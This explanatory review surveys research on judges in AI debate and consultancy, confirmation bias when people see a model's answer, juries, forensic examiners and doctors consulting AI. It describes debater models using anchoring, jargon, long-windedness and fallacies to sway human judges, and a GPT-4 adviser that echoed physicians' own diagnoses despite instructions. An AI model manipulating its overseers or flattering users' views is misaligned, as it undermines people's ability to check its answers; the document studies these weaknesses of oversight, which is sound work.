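When the consultant opposed them, judges gave up their recorded answer in about 60% of sessions. Rahman and colleagues write that disagreement often triggered resistance, but too little resistance seems to have been the bigger problem, since half of the judges who began with the right answer abandoned it after a single consultant argued against it. Judges did show some discernment, as good arguments persuaded them more often than bad ones did.

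An opponent mainly helped judges keep right answers. Among judges who were at least 70% confident in a right answer, 27% abandoned it after consultancy, which has no opponent, and 13% after debate. Debate corrected 62% of the wrong answers that judges held with low confidence, 50% of those held with moderate confidence and 33% of those held with high confidence. Confident judges may have been entrenched, or they may just have had more reasons for their view to begin with. The experiment measured how strongly judges held their beliefs, but not the effect of writing them down.

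### Model judges

Carro and colleagues got much less consistent results from weaker models, which would have to do most of the judging if developers automated debate training. The models in this table had no instructions about what to believe.

| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
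| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. Most of these models had probably learned the facts in training, so a debate could add little. Gemma showed the opposite of entrenchment. Its accuracy would have stayed at about 72% if it had kept its first answers, but the debates led it to abandon so many right answers that it ended up no better than a coin flip.

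Carro and colleagues then told judges what to believe about each general topic, and the belief was true in half of the cases and false in the other half. Debate made Claude Sonnet 4 more likely to answer in line with the belief it was given. Its accuracy rose from 91% to 93% when the belief was true and fell from 13% to 8% when it was false. A consultant had the opposite effect, with accuracy falling from 92% to 75% when the belief was true and rising from 11% to 21% when it was false. Debates and consultants may differ in this way because a debate always includes a case for what the judge already thinks, whereas half of the consultants argued only against it.

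That would be worrying in a judge, but it wasn't true of every model. When Gemini 2.5 Pro had a false belief, debate raised its accuracy from 4% to 20%. The instructions also told judges to answer from the assigned perspective and to revise it if the debate gave them strong reasons. A model that kept its false belief may only have been following the first of these instructions.

### Judges who already know the model's answer

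In these experiments, a judge had no reason to trust one side more than the other. But an engineer who uses a capable model every day knows the model's answer and that it is usually right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied judges in the engineer's position in *Confirmation bias*. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for, notice and believe information that fits what one already thinks.

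In their first study, 192 people each got four hard questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Participants recorded a probability for each answer, talked to a model that was right on three questions out of four, and then revised their probabilities. A random half first read two arguments by a model, one for each answer.

Reading both arguments made people defer to the model less. With the average shift, someone who began at 50% confidence in the model's answer would have ended at about 83% without the arguments and about 74% with them. People who read both arguments were also more accurate on the questions the model got wrong, but those were only a quarter of the total, so there was no clear overall gain. Final accuracy was 73% with the arguments and 69% without them, while accepting all the model's answers would have given 75%.

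The finding about the model's wrong answers came from an analysis the researchers hadn't planned in advance, so it needs to be replicated. It does match Kenton and colleagues' finding that an opponent helped model judges most when the first model was wrong.

The second study gave people more time and better tools. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered up to 48 questions each, in this order:

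1. They recorded a probability for each of two answers.
2. They read GPT-4's answer and its reasons, knowing that it was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".
3. They recorded a new probability.
4. They researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using AI.
5. They recorded a final probability.

Half of them also received a list of questions from GPT-4 that might help them check its answer. The list made no overall difference to their accuracy, which was 73% with it and 74% without it. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time.

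When GPT-4 was wrong, people became more confident in its answer after reading it, and still more confident after researching it. This happened even in the second group of recruits, who earned an extra $15 for most of the questions they got right. The participants' notes, which Recchia and colleagues published in 2026, suggest how this happened. One participant who became more confident in a wrong answer wrote, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer." Several others also treated finding no contradictions as confirmation.

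If a search would probably have turned up an error, finding none is some evidence that there isn't one. But these questions were specialised and the searches were poor tests, so finding no error was weak evidence. When GPT-4 got a question wrong, experts thought that only 39% of the lines of research it suggested were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

These results are evidence against the idea that a private record protects independence. Each participant wrote down an estimate before seeing GPT-4's answer, and still moved towards that answer afterwards. But an estimate close to 50% is a weak commitment, and participants in the first study averaged only 55% accuracy before any help. They also recorded a second probability just before starting their research, when most of them already leaned towards GPT-4's answer. They may have used the research to defend that second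 position.

Doing the research before seeing the answer might have worked better. Ten other people answered the questions using only web searches and averaged 73%, about the same as everyone else. Two of them scored higher than all 106 participants who had seen GPT-4's answers, and two scored lower than almost all of those participants. With ten people, this is only weak evidence that seeing the answer first narrows what people find.

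Recchia and colleagues also warn about what they call implicit consultancy. A judge who can guess what a model would answer may lean towards that answer before the model has given it, so hiding the model's answer wouldn't remove the bias. For example, if a company asks an evaluator whether its new model is trustworthy, the evaluator knows what the model would say, and may also know which answer the company would like.

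### What judges hear first

A judge can also settle on an answer early in a debate because of anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first information one receives. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested whether debaters could exploit this tendency. They used four detective stories with known culprits. In each debate, one model accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect.

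Each story had an ordinary debate and versions in which one side used a manipulative style. In the anchoring versions, that side changed where facts from the opening appeared in its argument. In other versions, it used long-windedness, jargon or logical fallacies. Each of 369 people read one debate and named the culprit.

| Style | Shift towards the side using it | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 9.2 points | −2.4 to 20.4 |
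| Long-windedness | 11.1 points | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| Jargon | 7.2 points | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Fallacies | 7.1 points | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| All four together | 8.6 points | 2.9 to 14.2 |

The combined result is statistically significant, so at least some of these styles probably work. The interval for anchoring runs from a very large effect in the expected direction to a small one in the opposite direction, so the experiment can't establish that anchoring alone swayed anyone. Liu and colleagues also kept only manipulated debates that had swayed at least one of six model judges and pushed none the other way, so a typical attempt at manipulation would presumably have less effect.

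The order of speakers seems to matter more. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the true culprit spoke first, and 41% of the time when it spoke second. But the order never changed within a story. The side accusing the true culprit spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, so the gap could also arise because the second pair was harder to solve.

By contrast, 2025 experiments by Carro and colleagues suggested that a judge may favour whoever speaks second, so they had their debaters write simultaneously. Running each debate in both orders would, on average, cancel a bias toward the first or second speaker.

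The judges in the detective experiment didn't have to commit to anything until the end, so at most it shows that an early impression can act like a commitment. Judges who correctly said afterwards which side had used a manipulative style had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Spotting the manipulation may have helped them resist it, but some of them may have found fault with a side because they had already rejected it.

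### Juries that vote first

In *Inside the Jury* (1983), Hastie, Penrod and Pennington showed a re-enacted murder trial to 69 mock juries and recorded their deliberations. Some juries were verdict-driven, meaning that they voted early and jurors then cited evidence for the side they had chosen. Others were evidence-driven and put off voting while they tried to agree on what had happened.

Evidence-driven deliberation takes longer and produces more consensus, according to *Student progress decision-making in programmatic assessment*, which applies jury research to the grading of medical students. Verdict-driven deliberation tends to set jurors against one another. *Diverging Decisions?*, a comparison of ways to reach a verdict, notes that verdict-driven juries are also more likely to hang, or fail to agree on a verdict.

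The mock juries in the 1983 study chose for themselves whether to vote early, so the result may not show that public positions harden. Jurors who can tell that they disagree sharply may call for a vote at once, in which case the disagreement causes the early vote rather than the reverse. A hung jury is also not necessarily a worse one. If the evidence is ambiguous, failing to agree may be the most honest outcome, and an early vote may stop a hesitant minority from going along with the loudest jurors' story.

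Jurors who have publicly committed to a position often change their minds. *Student progress decision-making in programmatic assessment* reports that about 90% of verdicts match the majority's position on the first ballot. If the jury must be unanimous and the first vote was split, the minority had to give way to reach such a verdict. When jurors vote aloud in turn, some also adjust their vote to match earlier ones, so a public position may have been conformity from the start. A secret written ballot would prevent this.

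Keeping quiet about a position doesn't remove bias either. *Diverging Decisions?* describes research in which mock jurors were better at recognising evidence that supported the verdict they preferred, and sometimes remembered evidence that nobody had presented.

Some courts allow jurors to discuss a case while the trial is still going on. Palo Alto University's *Predeliberation Juror Discussion Leads to Bias in Jury Deliberation* describes research in which early discussion biased verdicts towards the later evidence. If early discussion had hardened jurors' views, it should have helped the prosecution, which presents its evidence first. One proposed explanation is that jurors neglect the early evidence in their final deliberations because they feel they have already covered it. Bronfman and colleagues found the reverse, a bias towards earlier evidence, with streams of numbers. Both results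 can be right, because discussing evidence differs from deciding on a verdict, but together they show that early engagement doesn't always favour early evidence.

### Recording the evidence before seeing the suspect

In 2004, the FBI matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon who had nothing to do with the attack. The US Justice Department's inspector general later concluded that the examiners had partly reasoned backwards. After studying Mayfield's prints, they began to see features in the smudged Madrid print that weren't there.

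Linear sequential unmasking is a procedure designed to keep a suspect's data from biasing how a forensic examiner reads the evidence. Dror, Thompson and colleagues describe it in *Context Management Toolbox* (2015). The examiner first analyses the trace from the crime scene alone, and records its features and how confident they are in them. The examiner then sees the suspect's fingerprint or DNA profile. They may revise the first analysis within limits, and must document each change.

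*Changes in Latent Fingerprint Examiners' Markup Between Analysis and Comparison* (2015), by Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, shows why the written record matters. In the study, 170 examiners marked the features of a crime-scene print before and after seeing a print to compare it with. In about 90% of the matches they declared, the examiners had added or removed features after seeing the second print. Only one match in the study was false, and the examiner who declared it had added most of the matching features after seeing the second print.

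So the written analysis showed where the second print had influenced the examiners, but it didn't prevent that influence. Many of the changes were probably improvements, since a clear print can show an examiner where to look in a smudged one. A complete ban on revision would prevent those improvements too.

Unlike a debate judge who picks an answer in advance, the fingerprint examiner commits to observations before reaching a verdict. The examiner has no conclusion to defend at that point, because they don't know whether a given ridge will count for or against the suspect. Evidence-driven juries also start with what happened and leave the verdict until later. Similarly, before asking a model whether a program is safe, an engineer could list the inputs that the program fails to check. If the answer was "no flaw", the engineer could then ask the model about specific items on the list. A recorded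 hunch of "60% likely to have a flaw" would be much easier to abandon than the list.

### Doctors who decide before or after an AI

Medical researchers have compared judging before and after seeing advice more directly than debate researchers have. Advice shown alongside a case can override a doctor's own judgment. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, discusses an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the rest.

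AI advice also sways people when it only lists options. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), an AI listed treatment plans for clinicians to consider. Clinicians who saw good plans chose one of them 57% of the time, compared with 30% for clinicians with no AI. Those who saw poor plans chose one of them 18% of the time, compared with 2% for clinicians with no AI. The size of the shift didn't differ significantly between good and poor advice.

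Having doctors record their own opinion first should reduce this influence. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology specialists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, then saw an AI's estimate and gave a final one. The influence of the advice is

(final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

which is 0 for someone who ignores the AI and 1 for someone who adopts its answer. The average was 0.51. A specialist who began at 40% and saw an AI estimate of 60% would typically have ended up at about 50%.

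*Stuck on Suggestions* calls this moderate anchoring on the AI. But settling halfway between the two estimates would be sensible if the AI and the specialist were equally accurate and made unrelated mistakes. We also can't tell from the average what effect making a first estimate had, since that would require comparison with a second group who saw the AI's estimate before giving their own.

In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 70 American physicians to consult a customised version of GPT-4 either before or after working out a diagnosis. An expert panel that didn't know which group an answer came from scored the diagnoses, the reasoning and the proposed next steps. Physicians averaged 85% when they consulted the AI first and 82% when they consulted it afterwards, a difference that could be due to chance. Both groups scored higher than physicians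 without AI, who scored 75%.

Physicians scored about nine points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, when the AI went first than when they did. If early independent judgment simply improved decisions, we would expect the opposite. But GPT-4 alone did at least as well as the physicians who used it, so a procedure that made them rely on it more would tend to raise their scores. With a less reliable AI, the same procedure could lower them.

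These physicians still changed some of the answers they had recorded. After they consulted the AI, their scores on the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83.

The early record caused another problem, because the physicians pasted their answers into the AI along with the case. Everett and colleagues had instructed the AI to analyse the case independently before looking at those answers, but it failed to do so. In a sample of cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them, and 3% when it hadn't. An engineer who asks an AI "I think this code is fine, do you agree?" also risks getting their own opinion back instead of a second one. A record meant to protect independence therefore has to be hidden from the adviser too.

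An earlier experiment comes closer to separating protection from hardening. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with help from an AI. Those who had to enter a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, and less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. They became harder to influence in general, which suggests hardening more than protection. The sample was small, but the radiologists had entered their answers privately, so the result conflicts with the hypothesis about private records.

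Patients may prefer doctors to commit to an opinion before consulting an AI, whether or not this improves accuracy. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, people who read descriptions of medical consultations had less trust in doctors who used an AI for diagnosis. This drop in trust disappeared if the doctor had reached an independent opinion first.

### Private notes and public positions

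The classic experiment on privacy is Deutsch and Gerard's *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences Upon Individual Judgment* (1955). Participants compared the lengths of lines. Some wrote their answer on a sheet that they would sign and hand in. Others wrote it on a sheet that they would throw away, or on a child's drawing pad that they wiped clean after each answer. The rest wrote nothing. Participants then learned that everyone else in the group had given an obviously wrong answer.

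Writing an answer down made people much less likely to follow the group. Those who wrote on a sheet that nobody else would read resisted about as much as those who signed theirs, while those who used an erasable pad resisted less. Apparently the lasting record mattered, and an audience added little. The group was always wrong when it disagreed, so the experiment doesn't show whether the same people would also have resisted a group that was right.

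Groups of judges give some idea of how an audience behaves. Carro and colleagues had some of their human judges read the debate, answer alone, and then discuss the question in small groups. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it, so on balance the discussion neither corrected their errors nor spread them. A vote among judges' separate answers, weighted by confidence, was 65.3% accurate.

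Model judges were less likely to keep their answers when they discussed them in a group. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority changed their answer during discussion 25% of the time, compared with 8% for judges in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, the minority gave in 54% of the time, and the panels' accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. Minority judges with the right answer gave in somewhat more often than those with the wrong one. These results are evidence against the idea that stating a position to others makes a judge hold to it more firmly.

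The result depended on the make-up of the panel. In panels of seven that mixed models from different companies and assigned them different personal backgrounds, minority judges with the wrong answer switched 28% of the time, while those with the right answer switched only 11% of the time. Discussion raised the accuracy of these mixed panels from 58% to 64%. Carro and colleagues varied the models and the backgrounds together, so either could be responsible. Judges in both kinds of panel recorded their answers and then stated them to the others, but the right answers tended to survive only in the mixed panels.
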